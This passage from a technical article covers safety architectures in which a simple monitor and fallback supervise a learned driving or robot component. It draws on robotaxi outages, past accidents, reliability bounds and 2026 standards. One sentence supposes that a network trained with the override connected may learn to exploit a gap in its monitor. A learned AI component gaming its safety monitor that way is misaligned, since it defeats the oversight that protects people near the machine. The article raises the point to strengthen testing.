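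Suppose 20 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request from a car, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If a power cut raises demand from 10 requests a minute to 50, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. The backlog grows even though the cars' software has not changed and every car is following its normal procedure.

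At a hearing in January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Later that month, Waymo (2026) disclosed in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the area affected by the blackout between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help.

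That figure overstates the effect of the dark signals, because it includes stops for congestion and other ordinary causes. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 required someone to retrieve the car. But Waymo did not say how long the stops lasted, so its figures don't show how badly the cars blocked traffic. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

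Waymo introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals and can mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there send requests less often. This should help in another power cut, but a flood or an earthquake could cause a surge in other kinds of requests.

The outage could also have disabled several protections at once. It cut power at some of Waymo's facilities, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that it disrupted mobile networks. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so the published evidence does not show that lost connections contributed.

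In a larger simultaneous failure, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, according to a traffic police officer quoted by The Express Tribune (2026). The police called it a "system failure". Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that some passengers were stranded on an expressway and that there were minor collisions but no injuries.

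A later column on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), blames a lost connection to Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a stop-in-place strategy. The column is not an official finding, but if it is right, the fallback depended on the connection, so losing the link stopped every car at once, including those on fast roads. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the service resumed in parts of the city in August, after about four months. It adds that one passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly and the system ended the call each time.

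The two failures call for different remedies. In San Francisco, the cars could drive but were waiting for permission, so Waymo needed to reduce unnecessary requests. In Wuhan, if the column is correct, the cars needed to be able to leave the traffic lane without a connection. Neither remedy would help a car with a flat battery. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco in July 2026.

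Operators can look for stops with a shared cause by comparing when and where cars stop across the fleet. Independent stops should be scattered, so a cluster suggests a shared cause, such as a server, a software release or a power cut. Operators can also simulate disconnecting the whole fleet at once and measure how many junctions it blocks. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis during one power cut, so remote staff may have to free particular cars first, because treating every request separately could leave them all stuck.

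A car that stops in a junction should move somewhere less obstructive and wait there if it can do so safely, unless it has just hit something. After any contact, it should stay still until someone has checked that it is safe to move. The Cruise car had just hit something it could not identify, so the robotaxi stoppages do not justify the manoeuvre that did so much harm in that accident.

### A blind spot in both parts

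In the Cruise accident, too, the same error affected both collision avoidance and the choice of response afterwards. Koopman reports that the software diagnosed the impact using object tracks from just before it, when the tracking software had already largely lost the pedestrian.

When the network and the decision module both miss the same object, the decision module logs no alarm, so testers need an independent record of the scene to find the error. If that record shows that each component misses 1% of pedestrians and that 0.5% of pedestrians are missed by both, then half of each component's misses are shared with the other.

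To find the source of a shared failure, testers can erase an object from one sensor or processing step at a time. If neither the cognitive architecture nor the decision module then reacts to the object, both depend on that step. The remedy is a separate route from sensor to decision module, and the Volvo simulation suggests how much this could help.

### Old data that arrives on time

A decision module can use old data even when every message arrives on time. Suppose a camera sends ten messages a second, and five build up while the module is briefly busy. If the module then reads the oldest first and never catches up, its data will always be half a second out of date. A car at 10 m/s moves 5 metres in that time.

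The Tempe log contains a related error. The plan to steer round the woman became unusable after only 0.3 seconds because it assumed that she would stay where she was. She kept walking while the car travelled about 6 metres.

Engineers should record the age of each measurement both when it arrives and when the module uses it. Warning signs include ages that increase steadily and values that repeat exactly while the machine is moving. The module should read the newest valid message, discard the backlog and check the message's age again just before it approves a command.

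### Repeated switching

Rapid switching between the cognitive component and the fallback produces a saw-tooth pattern in speed or distance. A count of interventions may make this switching look minor, because each intervention is brief and ends safely. Engineers should therefore also measure the time between switches and compare it with the time the machine needs to settle.

Each time the Tempe car's software changed the woman's label, it erased her earlier positions and had to estimate her movement again from scratch. Repeated switching between controllers, which did not happen in Tempe, can cause similar harm. Uber's later version keeps an object's previous positions when the label changes. A planner and a fallback that alternate should likewise share a record of recent obstacles and of the commands that reached the motors. This record limits the harm from each switch, and stricter conditions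 for returning control reduce the number of switches.

### An update that breaks an unwritten assumption

A new network can perform better in tests and still make the whole system less safe. Suppose an update averages a pedestrian's position over the last four images to reduce jitter. At ten images a second, the averaged position is 0.15 seconds out of date. The estimate improves for someone standing still, but it lags by 45 centimetres for someone running at 3 m/s, which uses up almost all of a half-metre safety margin. The average error still falls if most people in the test images are standing or walking slowly.

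The old network satisfied an unwritten assumption that its errors did not grow with a pedestrian's speed. Engineers can find such changes by replaying the same drives through both versions and comparing the decision module's decisions. They should explain every changed decision before release, even if the new network scores better overall. Once they find the assumption, they should add it to the interface contract.

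Public recalls rarely show whether an update introduced a fault. Cruise's April *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers up to 300 vehicles running certain software releases. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* states that the software could mispredict how articulated vehicles move and that a March update corrected the problem. This confirms that behaviour can differ between releases, but a fault limited to certain releases could still have come from older code that a new feature exposed.

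Changes outside the software can also invalidate a design's assumptions. In autumn 2017, Uber went from two people in each test car to one, after a new tablet made it easier to record events. The emergency design still depended on a person watching the road, but that person now also had to record events. A review limited to code would have missed the staffing change.

### Working from the symptom to the cause

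One accident can involve several of these failure modes. The Tempe log records a deliberate delay, a failed prediction and unstable labels, so investigators should check every row of the table even after they find a match.

| Failure mode | Sign in logs or tests | Closest known case | Design measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed intervention | Gap between recognising a hazard and braking | Tempe, 2018 | Brake moderately while checking, and keep a second braking system active |
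| Harmful fallback | Movement soon after contact, or a nearby person's track that disappears | Cruise, 2023 | Stay still until there is evidence that the area is clear |
| Interface mismatch | The two sides record different modes, or a command has no matching acknowledgement | Navy boats, 2025 (cause not confirmed) | Physical interlocks, and checks that do not need the other side's messages |
| Fleet-wide stop | Stops cluster in time and place, and the queue for remote help grows | San Francisco, 2025; Wuhan, 2026 | A fallback that works without a connection, and tests of the whole fleet |
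| Shared blind spot | No alarm in the module's log, although an independent record contains a hazard | Cruise, 2023 | A separate route from sensor to decision module |
| Stale data | Data age rises, or values repeat while the machine moves | Tempe, 2018 (a plan that no longer fitted the scene) | Check the age at the moment of use |
| Repeated switching | Switches come faster than the machine can settle | Tempe, 2018 (labels, not controllers) | Stricter conditions for return, and a shared record of recent events |
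| Update breaks an assumption | The module's verdict changes when engineers replay an old drive | Cruise recall, April 2023 (origin of the fault unclear) | Replay before release, and add the assumption to the contract |

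## Making the safety case and meeting the standards

An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assessors need one because no single proof or test covers a whole machine. Suppose the operator of the shuttle from the interface contract, which drives in daylight at up to 9.7 m/s, wants to claim that it causes fewer than one serious collision in 100,000 hours. Four claims have to support this:

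- The fallback controller is safe throughout the operational domain.
- The decision module hands over to it in time.
- The interface delivers what both parts assume.
- The remaining hazards are acceptable.

Engineers should list the evidence for each claim and also its *defeaters*, the findings that would make them withdraw it.

### Evidence and defeaters

The evidence for the fallback's safety claim is a proof about how it moves the shuttle, plus brake tests at full load on the steepest and wettest permitted roads. The proof assumes braking of at least 4 m/s². A single measured stop at 3.5 m/s² on a permitted road would invalidate the claim, because the shuttle would need 1.7 metres more to stop than the decision module allows for. A fault that triggers the fallback and also cuts the power to its brakes would invalidate it too.

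The claim about the decision module needs a proof of the switching rule, evidence that the running code matches the proved model, a limit on processing time, and tests that force the module to intervene at the edge of the recoverable set. None of these can replace another. For the robot in the nuclear waste store, the model check showed that the agent would eventually order a stop, but not how soon. Any intervention that begins outside the recoverable set defeats the claim, even if the shuttle hits nothing.

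To support the safety claim for the interface, engineers compare the two contracts, inject faults into every message field, and trace each of the module's inputs back to its sensor. A lens, clock or power supply that the cognitive architecture and the decision module share can undermine this claim even when every message passes its checks.

The last claim covers people the sensors never detect, collisions caused by false interventions, and stops in dangerous places. Engineers cannot prove it, and they should not decide alone what is acceptable, so the case needs a target agreed with the regulator. By the 3/λ rule, showing that serious collisions occur no more than once in 100,000 hours requires 300,000 hours without one. A hundred shuttles each driving ten hours a day would need 300 days. Until then, the operator can support only a weaker claim, perhaps with an attendant on board. Engineers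 should replay each of the attendant's takeovers to find out whether it prevented a collision.

The claims also rely on some of the same numbers. The module's switching distance depends on the fallback's braking rate and the age of the messages. If engineers extend the messages' expiry time without changing that distance, each part may still pass its own tests, but the shuttle could brake too late.

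### Why multiplying failure probabilities is wrong

A *demand* is a situation in which a system has to act to prevent harm. If two separate parts, or channels, each fail on one demand in 1,000, we can't conclude that both fail together on only one in a million, even if engineers developed their programs independently. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Some demands are harder than others, so if one channel fails, the demand was probably a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too.

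Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each channel fails on a tenth of these, independently of the other, and never fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, but both fail on one in 10,000, which is a hundred times more often than multiplication predicts. In general, the probability that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ is the chance that a program written for that channel would fail on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two channels find the same demands difficult. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, observe that estimating it from tests seems as hard as testing the whole system directly.

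### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by considering how likely the simple channel is to contain any critical fault, instead of how often it fails. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a failure probability of no more than one in 1,000 per demand. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

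They call such a channel "possibly perfect". A perfect channel never has a critical failure, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. Then

probability of system failure per demand ≤ p_A × p_B.

The proof has three steps:

1. Either channel alone can make the system safe, so the system fails only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
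2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel and does not vary between demands. Knowing about it therefore gives no information about whether the complex channel will fail on this demand, so the two probabilities multiply.

If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and assessors are 99% sure that the simple channel is perfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵.

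That number partly measures belief. Every shuttle in a fleet runs the same decision module. There is a 99% chance that the module never misses anything, and a 1% chance that the fleet fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. The average across the two cases is 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, but the fleet may never fail at that rate.

Testers can estimate p_A directly. About 3,000 representative demands without a failure support a value of 10⁻³ with 95% confidence. Evidence for p_B comes from formal verification, analysis of the design and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing them. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues,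 2017) relaxes the requirement to "quasi-perfection", a failure probability so small that a whole fleet would probably never have a failure.

The two channels may also share a fault, such as a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a common-cause term C, which makes the bound C + p_A × p_B. With C at 10⁻⁵, the bound in their example is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better evidence reduced p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵. Britain's civil nuclear industry has a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause claims, so claiming a smaller C would need an unusually good argument.

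### Monitors that can do harm

A reactor's shutdown system waits for rare demands, whereas a decision module watches a component that is always in control. Littlewood and Rushby analyse this *monitored architecture* with rates per hour. The rate of missed hazards is at most

M₁ + F_A × P_B1.

F_A is how often the main component breaks a safety rule, and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at catching this. M₁ is the rate of misses that come from shared parts such as sensors. The rate of false interventions is at most

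M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2.

P_B2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at avoiding false interventions. F_B2 is how often it intervenes falsely if it is imperfect in this way, and M₂ again covers shared parts. The overall risk is the sum of each total multiplied by the harm that one such event could do.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a P_B1 of 10⁻³ is enough to reduce missed hazards substantially. The monitor also introduces the risk of false interventions. If these can do serious harm, P_B2 may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, but about 10⁻³ may be enough if failure-free tests support a value of 10⁻³ for F_B2.

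American Airlines Flight 903 is an example of a harmful intervention by a monitor. In May 1997, the Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. One of its monitors treated roll rates above 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, and so as evidence of a faulty data bus. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the alarm reset the bus, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have helped.

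In February 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarms unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby themselves would have monitored how the fuel was distributed between the tanks, which could have given a much earlier warning with few false alarms. They recommend taking the conditions to monitor from the assurance case, because a component's own requirements often contain the error.

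The analysis also assumes a safe response to the alarm. In a Simplex architecture the fallback provides that response, so engineers also have to include the rate of fallback failures, which is the rate of interventions multiplied by the probability that the fallback fails.

### Doubt about both numbers

Assessors don't know p_A or p_B exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the network fails a test because the engineers misunderstood a requirement, the decision module may be based on the same misunderstanding. Multiplying the two best estimates could then underestimate the probability that the system fails.

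Littlewood and Povyakalo's correction multiplies the claimed bounds and adds the doubts, and it holds however the doubts are related. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻³ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻², the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100,000.

The remaining 10% can dominate the average. In the worst case, both doubts come true together and both probabilities equal one. The average failure probability could then be as high as 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands, which is useless as a safety claim. If the assessor can rule out values of p_A above 10⁻² and of p_B above 0.1, the same method limits the average to about 6 × 10⁻⁵. An assurance case should therefore state whether its figure is a confidence limit or an average.

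### Applying the bound to learned components

Shared sensors weaken the bound most. The delivery van from the section on testing needs rescuing once every ten hours, but most of the dangerous events that go unprevented come from hazards the module cannot detect. These events belong in M₁, so a smaller P_B1 would barely lower the total.

A proof that the module meets its specification does not by itself justify a small p_B. Littlewood and Rushby define perfection as the absence of critical failures, and the specification may omit a hazard, such as a hot pan. They also treat the match between a monitored condition and the real hazard as a matter of reliability, because it varies from one demand to the next. For a vehicle or household robot, engineers should therefore estimate how often danger falls outside the rules and add that rate. If 1% of the van's dangerous actions broke no written rule,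 such actions would occur 10⁻³ times an hour, however good the module's code.

The mix of demands can also change. Suppose a network fails on one demand in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. If a tenth of the demands occur at night, p_A is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. If the operator adds evening services and half the demands then occur at night, p_A rises to about 5 × 10⁻³. With p_B at 10⁻², the bound rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, although the software has not changed. p_B does not depend on the mix, because a perfect module handles every demand. This is an advantage of the method, but only within the operational domain that the proof covers.

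Training a network with the override connected can link doubts about the network to doubts about the decision module, because the network may learn to exploit a gap in the module. Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule allows for such links, but testers still have to measure the network's probability of failure, p_A, on the final network with the override disconnected.

### What the rules require in December 2026

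According to *GURU*, guidance for nuclear power, aviation and space has converged on placing a learned component behind an independent monitor. The paper comes from a company that sells such a design, but it also states that the guidance documents do not form a single certification regime. Many of them are voluntary unless a regulator or a contract adopts them.

Two important aviation documents on AI are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the comment period closed in March and that the comments were still awaiting responses in September. EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International are jointly developing a standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983.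 EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December.

| Document | Status | Treatment of a learned component under a simpler monitor |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 (aircraft) | Published, 2021 edition | Describes this architecture, with a monitor, a switch and recovery functions |
| ISO 26262 (road vehicles) | Published, second edition, 2018 | Lets the monitor carry most of the integrity level if the parts are independent, but has no methods specific to machine learning |
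| ISO 21448 (road vehicles) | Published, 2022 | Covers hazards from poor performance without a fault, and prescribes no architecture |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (road vehicles) | Published, 2024, as a specification and not a full standard | Adds AI-specific work to the two standards above, including on data and the assurance argument |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Published, third edition, 2023 | Requires an assurance case and leaves the architecture to the designer |
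| IEC 61508 (general industry) | Published, second edition, 2010 | Recommends against using AI to correct faults above the lowest integrity level |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (companion on AI) | Published, 2024, guidance only | Describes a supervision function that keeps an AI component within safe limits |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed | Covers AI that assists people or works with them |
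| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft | Sets out a development process for the learned component itself |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from January 2027 | Requires outside assessment if a component with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function |

ASTM F3269 and ARP6983/ED-324 differ most in what they require of the learned component. The ASTM standard allows it to remain largely unverified because the safety argument relies on the monitor, switch and recovery functions. The SAE and EUROCAE draft requires evidence about the component's data, training and performance. According to slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning that ends before the system enters service, which excludes planners trained by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE plans a separate report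 on such planners for June 2027.

The draft also goes no higher than development assurance level C, whereas level A applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Littlewood and Rushby report that ARP4754, an aircraft development guideline, allows a level A system to combine a level C operational channel with a level A monitor. Even if the final standard keeps this limit, a learned planner at level C could therefore contribute to a level A function, provided that the decision module and everything it depends on met level A.

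The reliability bound is a reason to ask for some evidence about the learned component, because the rate F_A multiplies any imperfection in the monitor. The monitor also does not protect against hazards that its sensors miss.

EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, depends more on people. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, noted that aviation assurance relied on automation handing authority to a human when safety was in doubt, and the proposal still assumes that a person works with the system. EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. In June 2026, EASA released a concept paper that extends its guidance to symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and operations with no person present. That guidance is not part of NPA 2025-07,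 so an uncrewed aircraft whose fallback replaces the pilot falls outside the proposed rules.

The Machinery Regulation instead attaches duties to whichever component performs the safety function. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift truck whose AI detects people and applies the emergency brake. In that design, the learned detection network performs the safety function. If the AI only planned routes and a conventional laser scanner triggered the brake, the AI would probably not need outside assessment. But if the braking software used the network's list of detected people, the network would again be part of the safety function. The regulation's wording also leaves room for dispute about a network that stops learning before the machine goes on sale.

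The European Union's AI Act used to add its own duties for machines like the forklift. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this when it took effect on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply to machinery (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). The European Commission has until August 2028 to write replacements into the Machinery Regulation (Ståhl and Romani). In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards developed under the AI Act (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

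Ståhl and Romani, writing for Europe's trade unions, object that a standard cannot create a protection the law does not guarantee. They also state that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act. This is slightly overstated, because the regulation specifically requires outside assessment of self-evolving components, but it contains nothing as detailed as the AI Act's duties on training data.

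### What to argue again after a change

After engineers update the network, the proofs about the fallback and the decision module still apply if the module receives only commands from the network. Engineers have to measure the updated network's response time, how often it breaks the rules and how often it causes undetected hazards. If the module uses the network's estimates of lanes or pedestrians, they must also remeasure the errors in those estimates and review the module's margins.

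Frequent updates make the claim about remaining hazards hard to support. An operator that replaces the network every month can't complete the shuttle's 300-day test on any one version. It could carry over some of the evidence by showing, on replayed drives and new tests, that each version is no worse than the last. But a replay can't fully show what would have happened after the new network chose a different path. Updates therefore weaken a safety argument less if it relies mainly on the decision module than if it relies on the network's record.

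Engineers have to re-examine the interface claim when they fit a new sensor, even a better one. Suppose a new lidar has a longer range but takes 0.1 seconds longer to report. If the shuttle is travelling at 9.7 m/s and a pedestrian is running towards it, the gap between them will shrink by another 1.3 metres before the module receives the measurement. The engineers therefore have to set new error limits and expiry times, check again for shared causes, and repeat the forced interventions.

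Widening the operational domain affects all four claims and starts with a new hazard analysis. Suppose the operator wants to run the shuttle in heavy rain, where it can brake at only 3 m/s² and the detector's guarantees extend to 20 metres instead of 30. The highest safe speed, calculated as in the interface contract, falls from about 9.7 to 6.1 m/s. Hours of driving in dry weather provide no direct evidence of how often the detector misses people in heavy rain.

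Any change to the decision module's code also reopens the claim of perfection, because that claim is about one exact program.

The data that the operator collects should match the claims:

- The braking rate in every stop, with the load and road conditions, tests the claim about the fallback.
- The spare distance at every intervention tests whether the decision module acts in time.
- Message ages, rejected messages and disagreements between sensors test the interface.
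- Collisions, false interventions and hazards that reviewers find in a random sample of recordings test the claim about remaining risk.
- Hours driven in each kind of weather, light and traffic show whether the mix of demands has changed.

UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators and links them to claims in the assurance case. EASA likewise asks how operators will detect degraded performance, changes in the data, misuse and cyber threats after deployment.

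The operator should set a threshold for each measure in advance. If the safety case assumes 0.05 necessary interventions per hour, a fleet should record about 50 in 1,000 hours. If that rate is correct, the probability of recording 75 or more is below 1 in 1,000, so the operator should reopen the case at 75, even if every intervention succeeded.

If investigators trace a miss to the decision module's logic, the operator should act faster. The miss shows that the module is imperfect, so p_B, the probability of imperfection, becomes 1 and the bound in the example rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. Every vehicle runs the same module, so the operator should restrict the whole fleet until engineers replace it.
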